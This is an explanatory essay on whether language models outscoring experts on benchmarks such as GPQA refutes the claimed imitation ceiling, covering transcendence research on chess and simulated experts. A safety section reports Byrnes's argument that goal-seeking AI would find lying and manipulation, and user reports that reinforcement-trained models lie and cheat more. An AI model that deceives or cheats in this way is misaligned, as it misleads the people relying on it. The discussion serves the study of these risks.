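# Does beating human experts on benchmarks show that AI has passed the imitation ceiling?

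## What the imitation ceiling is and why expert-beating scores matter to it

The imitation ceiling is a claimed limit on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The claim is that a model that learned by predicting human writing levels off near human ability, because human writing is all it learned to produce. Language models now outscore PhD-level experts on science questions and beat every human in programming contests. Whether these results refute the claim depends on how the models win. A model might reason better than any person, or it might reason no better than human specialists but have the knowledge of thousands of them, which no single person could hold.

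### How a language model learns, and how people test it

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for a probability of one hundredth. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the penalty. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's predictions, appends it to the text and repeats. People call this imitation because the model's output is built from its predictions of what a person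 would write next.

Developers then pay people to write good answers and train the model further on them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, still counts this as imitation, but of a smaller group. Developers also ask people to rate the model's answers and adjust its weights to favour answers that get high ratings. This trains the model to satisfy people's judgement of text, and people can often recognise a good summary that they could not have written. Newer models also go through outcome-directed training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards right answers whether or not a human would have produced them. It most resembles the self-play that produced superhuman chess and Go programs, which learned from whether they had won. Cunningham does not count learning from wins and losses as imitation.

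A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a human baseline is the score people get on the same test. Whether a model beats the human baseline can depend on which people took the test. In 2023, the best model scored 84% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. That was about twice the score of a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics, who got about 40%, but below the 90% scored by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

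### The ceiling claim and Yudkowsky's reply

People who expect rapid AI progress often argue that human ability is an arbitrary point on the scale, which chess programs reached and went straight past. Defenders of the ceiling claim accept this for chess programs but not for pretraining. They argue that a language model improves by approximating human writing more closely, so its gains should shrink as it nears the level of the best human writers, and the trend from one generation of models to the next shouldn't be extended far beyond that level. In this careful form, the claim applies only to pretraining. It is consistent with developers getting further by other means, such as outcome-directed training or software that lets a model check and revise its work, and with a model of merely human ability working far faster than any person.

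*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects the claim, but gives an example of the intuition behind it. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet, and a model can predict the internet perfectly without it. However, much of what people type records things outside themselves. Suppose the training data include many games played by Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. A model that predicted those moves perfectly would have to play chess as well as Stockfish, even though a person uploaded the games.

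In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes and post the product followed by the factors, but to predict the factors, a model must factorise the product. A scientist writes up a result after running the experiment, while the model has to predict the result without one. Writers also spend hours on a paragraph that a model must predict token by token, with a small, fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting exactly which error a person will make also takes more ability than being prone to that error. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so the task itself does not stop rewarding improvement at the human level.

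Several readers commented under the post that the best possible score on a training task is weak evidence of what a system with limited size and computation will achieve. Yudkowsky and his defenders answered that he was describing what the training rewards and made no claim about what any model learns. On that reading, his argument is sound and refutes the claim that a predictor of human text *cannot* exceed humans, but it leaves open whether pretraining levels off in practice. For example, a model given a product of two huge primes will very probably never learn to factorise it, and will do best by spreading its probability over plausible digits.

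A model may not learn an ability even when training rewards it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), imagines an AI that must predict the planetary positions in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that found them would predict his notes better. However, a footnote notes that language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The page treats whether present architectures and data suffice as a separate question. Its early 2025 assessment was that models were not quite there, and a later addition says that AIs had begun to do new mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

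### The safety argument that rests on the ceiling

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post said the question had become academic by 2024, since nobody was building powerful models by pretraining alone. But it still matters to a dispute about safety. AI assistants have mostly seemed friendly and willing to follow instructions, and people disagree about how reassuring this is.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has come closest to a complete statement of the sceptical case. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that, in practice, only two things can explain an AI that does impressive things. One is imitative learning, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. An AI that imitates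 people is not ruthless by default, because most people are not, but one that searches for whatever works will find lying and manipulation as readily as honest effort unless its designers prevent this, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how.

Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge. Humans invented writing, science and industry with no outside source of training data. He suggests that millions of today's language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years, would not do the same. An AI that could do it would have to run on consequentialism, whether it was a modified language model or something new. For this reason, he told the podcast host Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that how nice Anthropic's model Claude is gives no evidence either way about more powerful future AI.

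Other writers make parts of the same case. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 post, argues that language models are safe for the same reason they will not found new sciences, so removing the limit on their ability would also remove the limit on their danger.

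None of these works connects the argument to test scores step by step. A reconstruction that does so, mostly from Byrnes's premises, would run as follows:

1. Today's assistants get both their competence and their decency from predicting what people write.
2. Competence from that source levels off near human ability.
3. An AI far beyond human ability must therefore get its competence from somewhere else, most likely from a process that selects whatever succeeds.
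4. Decency does not come along with competence of that kind.
5. So the good record of today's assistants tells us little about such an AI.

The premise about where competence comes from is the one most open to challenge from recent events. Byrnes (2025) defends it in *Foom & Doom 2* with an example he admits is partly invented. Ask a model for a difficult proof, and the chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings and 30% after outcome-directed training. Pretraining, the imitation stage, then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, but nearly all of the benchmark score comes from outcome-directed training, which raises it from 1% to 30%. Byrnes warns that his premise may stop being true if outcome-directed training grows enough.

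Critics also dispute the idea that competence from imitation levels off. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post argued that because humans invent things, a really good imitator of humans would too. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a subject, without having learned to imitate the learning in between.

### What the scores would do to the argument

If models beat experts only by combining the knowledge of many specialists, without reasoning better than those specialists in any one field, the safety argument still holds. A model that answers like a hydrologist on rivers and like an entomologist on beetles is still reproducing human thinking, and its good behaviour is still that of a system that does so.

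If models really reason better than any person, what follows depends on which part of their training made that possible. If imitation alone was enough, the ceiling claim is false. An AI could then surpass humans through the same kind of training that made it decent, and the conduct of today's models would be good evidence of how it would behave. If outcome-directed training was responsible, imitation might still have a ceiling, but some of today's assistants would already have passed it by the route Byrnes fears, and their conduct would be direct evidence, good or bad, about that route. Byrnes sees bad signs, citing heavy users who say that models with outcome-directed training lie and cheat more than their predecessors. The post *Alignment will happen by default* disagrees, arguing that models have kept getting smarter and stayed nice as developers have added more reinforcement learning.

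A simpler version of the worry doesn't depend on imitation. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. By his reasoning, convincing proof that models were superhuman across the board would mean the easy period was over, however they had acquired their abilities.

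Whether an AI system has passed human ability is a separate question from whether imitation alone has passed it, though people often confuse the two. Published scores usually come from finished products that have been through every stage of training, sometimes with tools and many attempts per question, so they are evidence only about the system. To test imitation alone, researchers need a model that was never rewarded for right answers, or a comparison of one model before and after it was. A contest win by a model that was rewarded for right answers therefore does not refute the claim that imitation has a ceiling. Even if that claim is true, the systems people use may not stay near human level.

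### Which humans a model has to beat

Answering either question also requires a definition of "human ability". Cunningham offers four senses of "superhuman", each comparing the model's average squared error with a different human error. Here *a* is the correct answer to a question, *âᵢ* is the answer of person *i* out of *m* people, and E is the average over all questions.

| Human standard | Cunningham's term | The human error to beat | Value in the example |
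|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | weak | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 12.8 |
| Crowd answer | medium | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] | 0.5 |
| Best single expert | strong | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 8 |
| Best human on each question | super-strong | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 0 |

In the example, three people estimate two quantities. Ann is right on the first and 6 too high on the second, Ben is 4 too high and then right, and Cal is 4 too low and then 3 too low. Averaging cancels most of their mistakes, so the crowd does far better than Ben, the best single expert. If all three had erred in the same direction, by 1, 5 and 6 on each question, the crowd's squared error would have been 16 and the best person's 1. This is why Cunningham says that the medium and strong senses have no fixed order. On tests with right and wrong answers, the crowd's answer is decided by vote, and a question counts as solved by the best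 human if any tested person or team solved it.

A model can beat the average expert, the experts' vote and the best single expert through breadth alone. Imagine ten specialists from ten fields taking a four-option test with equal numbers of questions from each field. Each answers every question in their own field correctly and guesses on the rest, for an expected score of 32.5%. A vote among them fails when enough of them guess the same wrong option. A model that matches the right specialist on every question scores 100%, with no better reasoning than theirs in any field. It only ties with the best human on each question, because one of the specialists knew each answer. Cunningham thinks an imitator needs something more to beat that standard, such as combining what different people know.

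Beating the best human on each question is only as demanding a standard as the panel makes it. If the panel has no hydrologist, a model with broad knowledge can beat everyone on a hydrology question without knowing more than a hydrologist would. A win over a dozen people is therefore weaker evidence than a win over a whole field. The answer key can also make the standard impossible to meet. Where human judgment defines the correct answer, as in much language comprehension, Cunningham points out that no model could beat humans in this super-strong sense. A model that outscores people on such a test either answered more consistently than they did or was compared with amateurs on a key written by experts.

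A fifth standard, which Cunningham does not list, is solving problems that nobody has solved. An AI cannot meet it through breadth of knowledge, because there is no specialist's answer to reproduce. The solution therefore has to be checked another way, such as through a proof that others can verify. It still counts for more if many capable people had seriously tried the problem.

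## How a model that only imitates can outscore every person it learned from

Robots and game-playing programs that learn from demonstrations are generally meant to replicate an expert's behaviour, not to find better solutions than the expert does, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). A language model, however, learns from many people, who know different things and make different mistakes. Cunningham lists five ways an imitator can outperform them. It can average out the noise in people's answers, answer each question like the specialists who write about it, or interpolate between what different people know. It can also start from better assumptions about the world (priors) than people have, or exploit tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it.

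### Why copying a group gives only its average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect its name and an exact definition. Suppose *k* experts produced the training data. Given a question *x*, expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*), and a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores the answer. R(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns over the test questions. The learned predictor *f̂* achieves transcendence when

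R(*f̂*) > maxᵢ R(*fᵢ*),

that is, when it earns more than the best single expert over the whole test. It can do so without answering any question that all the experts got wrong.

If every expert is equally likely to answer every question, a perfect imitator never outscores the best of them. The pretraining penalty is smallest when the model gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it, so the ideal model is *f̂* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *fᵢ*. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so R(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ R(*fᵢ*), and an average cannot exceed its largest term. For example, if one expert is right 90% of the time and four are right 52.5% of the time, a perfect imitator of all five is right 60% of the time, which matches the average expert but is 30 points below the best one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn any function, so a bigger model would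 not help.

### How a low temperature turns the average into a vote

The imitator in that proof answers by drawing at random from its predicted probabilities. Developers can change the draw without further training by setting a number called the temperature, *τ*. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, it answers "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Near zero it gives the most likely answer every time. That is the answer the experts gave most often, so the model in effect takes a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the winner of this vote earns more reward than the best expert.

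How much can a vote gain? The French mathematician Condorcet worked on this in 1785. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and they err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, this probability keeps rising towards 1 as the group grows, provided that the errors remain independent and everyone is equally competent and does better than a coin toss.

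The weakest assumption here is that people's votes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never influence one another's votes still share evidence, concepts and methods, and a misleading piece of evidence pushes them all the same way. In the extreme case, all five people learned everything from one textbook and make the same mistakes, so their vote is right 60% of the time. In a milder, more realistic case, each person is right on 70% of ordinary questions, which make up 80% of the test, and on 20% of misleading ones, which make up the rest. Everyone still scores 60% overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the majority vote of a large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

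| How people err | One person | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Independently, but some questions mislead most people | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| All make the same mistakes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The misleading questions make no visible difference with five voters, but with 101 they cap the score at 80%. Adding more voters only makes the crowd more likely to get those questions wrong.

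Even when errors are independent, the majority vote is right much less often than the best human on each question. At least one of the five people is right 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), while their majority is right 68% of the time. Numerical estimates are an exception, because an average can be exactly right even when every individual guess is wrong.

A model can also beat a single person by imitating only that person. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who knows the best answer but gives a random one some of the time. The best answer is still the most common, so a low-temperature model gives it every time. They prove a similar result for specialists who are right in their own field and guess elsewhere, like the ten specialists in the previous section's four-option test. On a hydrology question, the hydrologist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so the right option gets a probability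 of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 and each wrong option gets 0.225. At a low temperature, the model picks the right option every time. Unlike ten people voting once, the ideal model has unlimited data on how each person answers, so the guesses spread evenly and the hydrologist's knowledge puts the right option ahead.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on chess games from a collection of about a billion that people had played on the website Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. It never saw the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500 (a higher rating means a stronger player). Each then played 300 games against the chess program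 Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths, and lost a game immediately if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers compared the moves that the model capped at 1000 made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have drawn at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. This fits a familiar picture of weak players, who play reasonable moves for a while and then blunder at a critical moment. Different players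 blunder in different ways, so the model rarely repeats their blunders at a low temperature, when it almost always plays the move it rates most likely.

A vote cannot remove an error that the voters share, so the variety of the training games matters. Zhang and colleagues measured variety by how unpredictable people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. The games capped at a player rating of 1000 were the most varied, and those capped at 1500 were the least. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, the stronger players' remaining errors come from things that none of them understand.

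This conclusion rests on only three models, and results from an earlier chess project are evidence against it. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models, each trained on human games at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. They report that every model plays above the level of its sources, and they compare the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. If the same explanation holds for the models trained at 1500 and 1900, games at those levels still contain errors that averaging can cancel. The failure at 1500 may then be partly due to the limits of a small model that plays from only a list of moves.

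### An invented world with simulated experts

Nobody can list what each chess player knows, so a chess experiment cannot show which player's knowledge a model used. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided this problem by inventing a world and its experts. They took a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. This gave them about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a fictional character died, that no model could have been trained on before. They then simulated experts, gave each one some true beliefs and some false ones, and generated paragraphs in which each expert wrote about an entity. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on these paragraphs and counted how many of the true facts it could complete.

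In the denoising version of the experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as the averaging proof predicts. The most likely answer is usually correct, even though most experts are wrong on any given question, because about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer while the other 80 are spread over many false ones. The experimenters drew each expert's false beliefs at random, which produces this spread, and they acknowledge that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

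Skill selection does not need mistakes to cancel, but it does need people to write mostly about what they know. Say that half of a test is on law and half on cryptography. A lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse, so each scores 70%. If both write equally often about both subjects, the average of the two also scores 70%. If each of them instead writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. It does this at a temperature of 1, with no vote at all, because the experts are no longer equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts *a* and *b*. Transcendence requires

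E[(*r_a* − *r_b*)(*g_a* − *g_b*)] > 0,

where *r_a* is the reward that expert *a* earns on a question, *g_a* is the probability that text on that question comes from *a*, and E is the average over the test. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

To test this, they divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters, gave each expert strengths in some of them, and varied how closely the experts kept to their strengths when writing. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they did not know. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues had already built selection into the training method in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022). Their algorithm estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation, filters out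 the weak behaviour, and learns a single policy that can beat the best demonstrator. It outperformed rival methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess.

On some subjects, the least knowledgeable people write the most. Cunningham gives astrology, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. He reports that when he asked GPT-4 about Virgos in 2023, it listed their traits as though they were facts.

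### Questions that no single expert could answer

Selection only works if someone in the training data knows the answer. Cunningham's interpolation, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, covers questions where several people each know part of the answer and nobody knows the whole. He demonstrates it with a small linear model, which a farming example can illustrate. Suppose a crop's yield depends on three treatments whose effects add up. Two growers each harvest 8 tonnes with all three treatments. The first harvests 4 tonnes without the second treatment, and the other harvests 6 tonnes without the third. Neither has tried leaving out both, and neither can work out the result from their own records. A model that learned from both sets of records can infer that the second treatment adds 4 tonnes and the third adds 2, so leaving out both gives 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 tonnes. If the treatments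 interact, their effects don't simply add up, and the model's answer will be wrong.

Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalization with two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. Each expert knew a single cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew what that writer had won. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the single facts and on two-step questions that lay within one expert's cluster. They then tested it on two-step questions that crossed between clusters. After training on all 80,000 questions, the model got 34% of the cross-cluster questions right, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. It completed almost all the single facts correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures.

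Their theory of when a model should learn to combine facts compares two solutions. A model can memorise the answer to each two-step question separately, or it can store each single fact once and learn a general rule for chaining them, which adds a fixed amount of complexity. If training favours the simplest solution, the model will start chaining when the two-step training questions outnumber the single facts by more than this amount. The experiment had 80,000 training questions and about 54,500 facts, so the model should have learned to chain unless the rule was very complex. Its score of 34% suggests that real training favours simple solutions only weakly.

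The largest improvement came from letting the model write down the intermediate name, here the screenwriter's, before answering. Accuracy on the cross-expert questions rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns skill generalization into skill selection, because each step is now a question that some expert could have answered.

Other experiments also show that models find it hard to combine facts without writing anything down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly learned invented facts, but could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a cause by training a small model from scratch and examining its layers. The lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate entity, but the upper layers had mostly learned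 to turn a finished answer into output. They could not take the second step unless the fact needed for it had already appeared as a second step in training. Running the same layers twice largely fixed the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, then showed that this kind of fix may not last under ordinary language-model training. Two versions of their looped design answered such questions almost perfectly after learning to predict only the answer. When the design had to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

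Large models do better, though not reliably. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on two-step questions about real facts, with written reasoning switched off. It used only questions for which the model knew each fact separately. The models answered 37–64% correctly from memory, but 100% when the facts were in the prompt. No model got more than 12% of the four-step questions right from memory. In the post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. A single well-read person could know many of these facts, so the tests measure the ability to combine facts, not transcendence.

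These failures only loosely limit models that can reason in writing, since such a model can recall a fact, write it down and then use it as though it were in the prompt. It may matter more that none of these experiments tests whether a model can notice that a connection is worth making, as a scientist must when connecting results from two fields. A question about the award won by a film's screenwriter already specifies which two facts to combine and in what order.

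### Better assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham's other two mechanisms do not depend on having many sources. The first concerns priors, the assumptions a learner uses to extend what it has seen to new cases. Cunningham's example resembles the one about Brahe's journal in the previous section. A model whose assumptions favour cycles could find one in the records that no astronomer had noticed, and so predict the next observation better than any of them. Cunningham adds that the model would use this true pattern if prompted to complete a sentence recording where observers saw Venus on a given date, but would answer with the human theory, as people do, if asked where Venus will be on that date.

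He found no clear case of a language model beating people in this way, and there is reason not to assume that one will, since models trained on orbits failed to learn Newton's laws, as mentioned in the previous section. The closest precedent is linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Research dating back to the 1950s found that it beat clinicians at judgements that depend on a small number of cues. Regression had better assumptions for that narrow job, but computers took decades longer to match people at judgements based on rich data such as images.

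A model can gain an advantage from people's tacit knowledge when recognising something good is easier than making it. People can tell whether a text is persuasive or a picture attractive, but they cannot fully state the rule they use, so they cannot work backwards from it to the best possible text or picture. A model that has learned to predict their judgements contains the rule in its weights, and a program can search for whatever the model scores highest. In Cunningham's main example, a model learned to write summaries from human ratings, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the comparison may be unfair, because it is unclear whether the human writers were aiming for what the raters preferred. The search also goes beyond imitation, because it selects whatever scores well, even if no person would have written it.

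### Which mechanisms amount to new reasoning

Skill selection is breadth and nothing more, since the model only matches the specialists in each field.

Denoising is harder to classify because it can lift a model above the best specialist in a single field, as it did in chess. So outscoring every specialist in their own subject is not enough to show better reasoning. The model wins by consistently choosing the answer its sources give most often, and it gains nothing where that answer is wrong. In the chess paper, Zhang and colleagues caution that they found "just denoising of errors" and no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert.

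People disagree about whether skill generalization counts as breadth or reasoning. Some call it breadth because people supplied every fact, and either grower, given the other's records, would have reached the same answer as the model. Others call it reasoning because nobody had the answer before, and researchers make discoveries by combining other people's results. Both sides could agree to test this by giving a competent person the same facts and seeing whether they reach the answer. If they do, the model's advantage was access to the facts. Otherwise, the model reasoned better than they did, at least on that question. The two-step questions are breadth by this test, since anyone who knows both facts can answer them at once. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that he had not yet found a crisp question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

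Superior priors would count as new reasoning by the same test, since the astronomers in his example have all the records and still miss the cycle. If a model reasoned from such priors after learning only to predict human text, it would directly refute the imitation ceiling. Tacit knowledge can help a model produce better work than people do, but only as far as people can recognise the improvement, and the search that finds this better work is no longer imitation.

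None of these mechanisms covers what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which their framework leaves out. In the later essay *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) argues that models trained on human judgement can solve problems up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond, and treats transcendence as an exception. He links the growing number of discoveries by language models to training against the real world.

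## Science exams with expert baselines

Most claims that AI has overtaken PhD-level scientists are based on exams that scientists have also taken. The best known is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by David Rein and colleagues. They tested experts both inside and outside their own fields, so the scores can show how much of a model's lead comes from breadth of knowledge.

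### How GPQA's makers measured experts

GPQA has 448 questions with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), so guessing scores about 25%. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts from the same field, who held or were working towards PhDs, tried to answer them. One practice question on *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, concerns a cancer that affects only people with two copies of a gene variant. Test-takers must work out what share of people carry a single copy if one person in 400 has the cancer. If the variant has frequency *q*, then *q*² = 1/400, so *q* = 0.05, and single-copy carriers make up 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of people, or 38 in 400. Someone who forgets the factor of two gets 19 in 400, which is another of the options.

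The in-field experts correctly answered 65% of all the questions Rein's team collected, including those it later discarded. In about a quarter of the cases where the experts disagreed with the question's author, they described how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 74%. Skilled people with PhDs, or studying for them, in other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on each question on average.

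AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, at most one of three non-experts answered each of these correctly. The team also required that both expert validators answered correctly, or that one did and the other made a clear mistake. Many accounts mention only the first case, but then the validators would have scored 100% on Diamond, and they scored about 81%.

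The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collects human scores on AI tests, lists this as one of two expert baselines for Diamond. The other, about 70%, comes from PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited.

| Who answered | Which questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In-field experts | Everything collected | 65% (74% after discounting recognised mistakes) |
| Out-of-field experts with web access | Everything collected | 34% |
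| In-field experts who validated the questions | Diamond | 81.2% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |
| Out-of-field experts | Diamond | 21.9% |

The validators' score is too high because their own answers decided which questions went into Diamond. If all the questions were equally hard and every expert had a 65% chance of getting each one right, keeping only those that two particular experts both got right would give those two 100% on the remaining questions, while a third expert would still score 65%. The same effect lowers the out-of-field score. Guessing should average 25%, but the team removed most of the questions that non-experts had got right, by luck or otherwise. OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so their 70% is the fairer baseline.

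By autumn 2026, the best models had passed both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, with 96.3%, missing about seven of the 198 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash follows with 95.3%. Vals AI's top score on 1 September was 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis shows the 65% expert figure beside its results, but that figure comes from the unfiltered collection, so the models' lead looks larger than it is.

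Developers do not seem to have exaggerated their scores. Epoch AI, a research group, reran the test on eight models from different developers and found no significant difference from the published results. For Grok 4, xAI had reported 87.5% and Epoch AI got 87%. The 26-point lead over people is also too large to be luck. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a score of 96% and 3.3 for a score of 70%.

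### What breadth explains

Breadth alone can give a model a large lead over human experts on GPQA. Suppose, using GPQA's figures, that an expert scores 65% in their own field and 34% in each of the other two. On an exam with equal numbers of questions from each field, they would average (65 + 34 + 34)/3 ≈ 44%. A model that scored 65% in all three fields would beat every such expert by about 21 points, without reasoning better than a specialist in any field.

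OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond. An expert who matched the 70% baseline in their own field and scored 34% in the other two would average 46%. GPT-4o would therefore have beaten that expert over the whole exam, while scoring 19 points below the in-field baseline.

The same calculation cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's 96% on Diamond. Diamond's expert baselines test each person in the science they trained in, so a model gains no advantage from also knowing the other two. A model that only matched the average in-field expert on every question would score about 70%, or 81% by the validators' more generous standard. Astra gets 3.7% of the questions wrong, about an eighth of the 30.3% that OpenAI's recruits get wrong.

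### What could explain the rest

Breadth may still matter within physics, chemistry and biology, because each is a huge subject and even two experts in the same subfield can know different things. A chemist might score 95% on the 30% of chemistry questions closest to their research and 59% on the others, for an average of about 70%. A model that matched the closest specialist on every question would then score 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show that skill selection among subfields could close the whole gap.

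The blog From the New World makes a stronger version of this argument. It says that GPQA tests highly specific expertise, because its makers deliberately removed questions that clever outsiders could work out, and that developers are wrong to use it to suggest above-human reasoning. This is a good reason not to equate a GPQA score with reasoning, but the questions may still test more than knowledge. An outsider can fail because they lack a fact or because they cannot carry out a calculation that specialists do routinely.

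OpenAI's results by subject suggest that both matter. In September 2024 the company announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. It was the first model to beat OpenAI's recruited experts on Diamond.

| Diamond questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
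| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |
| All | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 points |

o1's gain over GPT-4o was four times as large in physics as in biology. More knowledge alone wouldn't obviously explain that difference. It makes more sense if o1 had become better at using what it knew, since physics questions often require long calculations. But that is an improvement over GPT-4o, not necessarily over physicists. OpenAI concluded only that o1 was better at "solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

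Careless errors account for much of the human shortfall. The rule for choosing Diamond questions implies that Rein's team judged every validator error on them to be a clear mistake. So the validators' 19% of wrong answers were all slips of some kind, and a validator who never slipped would have scored 100%. The recruits' answers did not affect the selection, so some of their errors probably reflect real gaps in knowledge. If a quarter of their errors were slips, the same share as in the original experts' disagreements with question authors, removing those slips would raise their score from 70% to about 77%. A reader of the blog who has a PhD in organic chemistry wrote that most organic chemists with PhDs would get a particular question wrong unless they wrote out every possible product, and perhaps even then. A model that reliably writes them all out has a real advantage in diligence, but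 a chemist with enough patience could match it.

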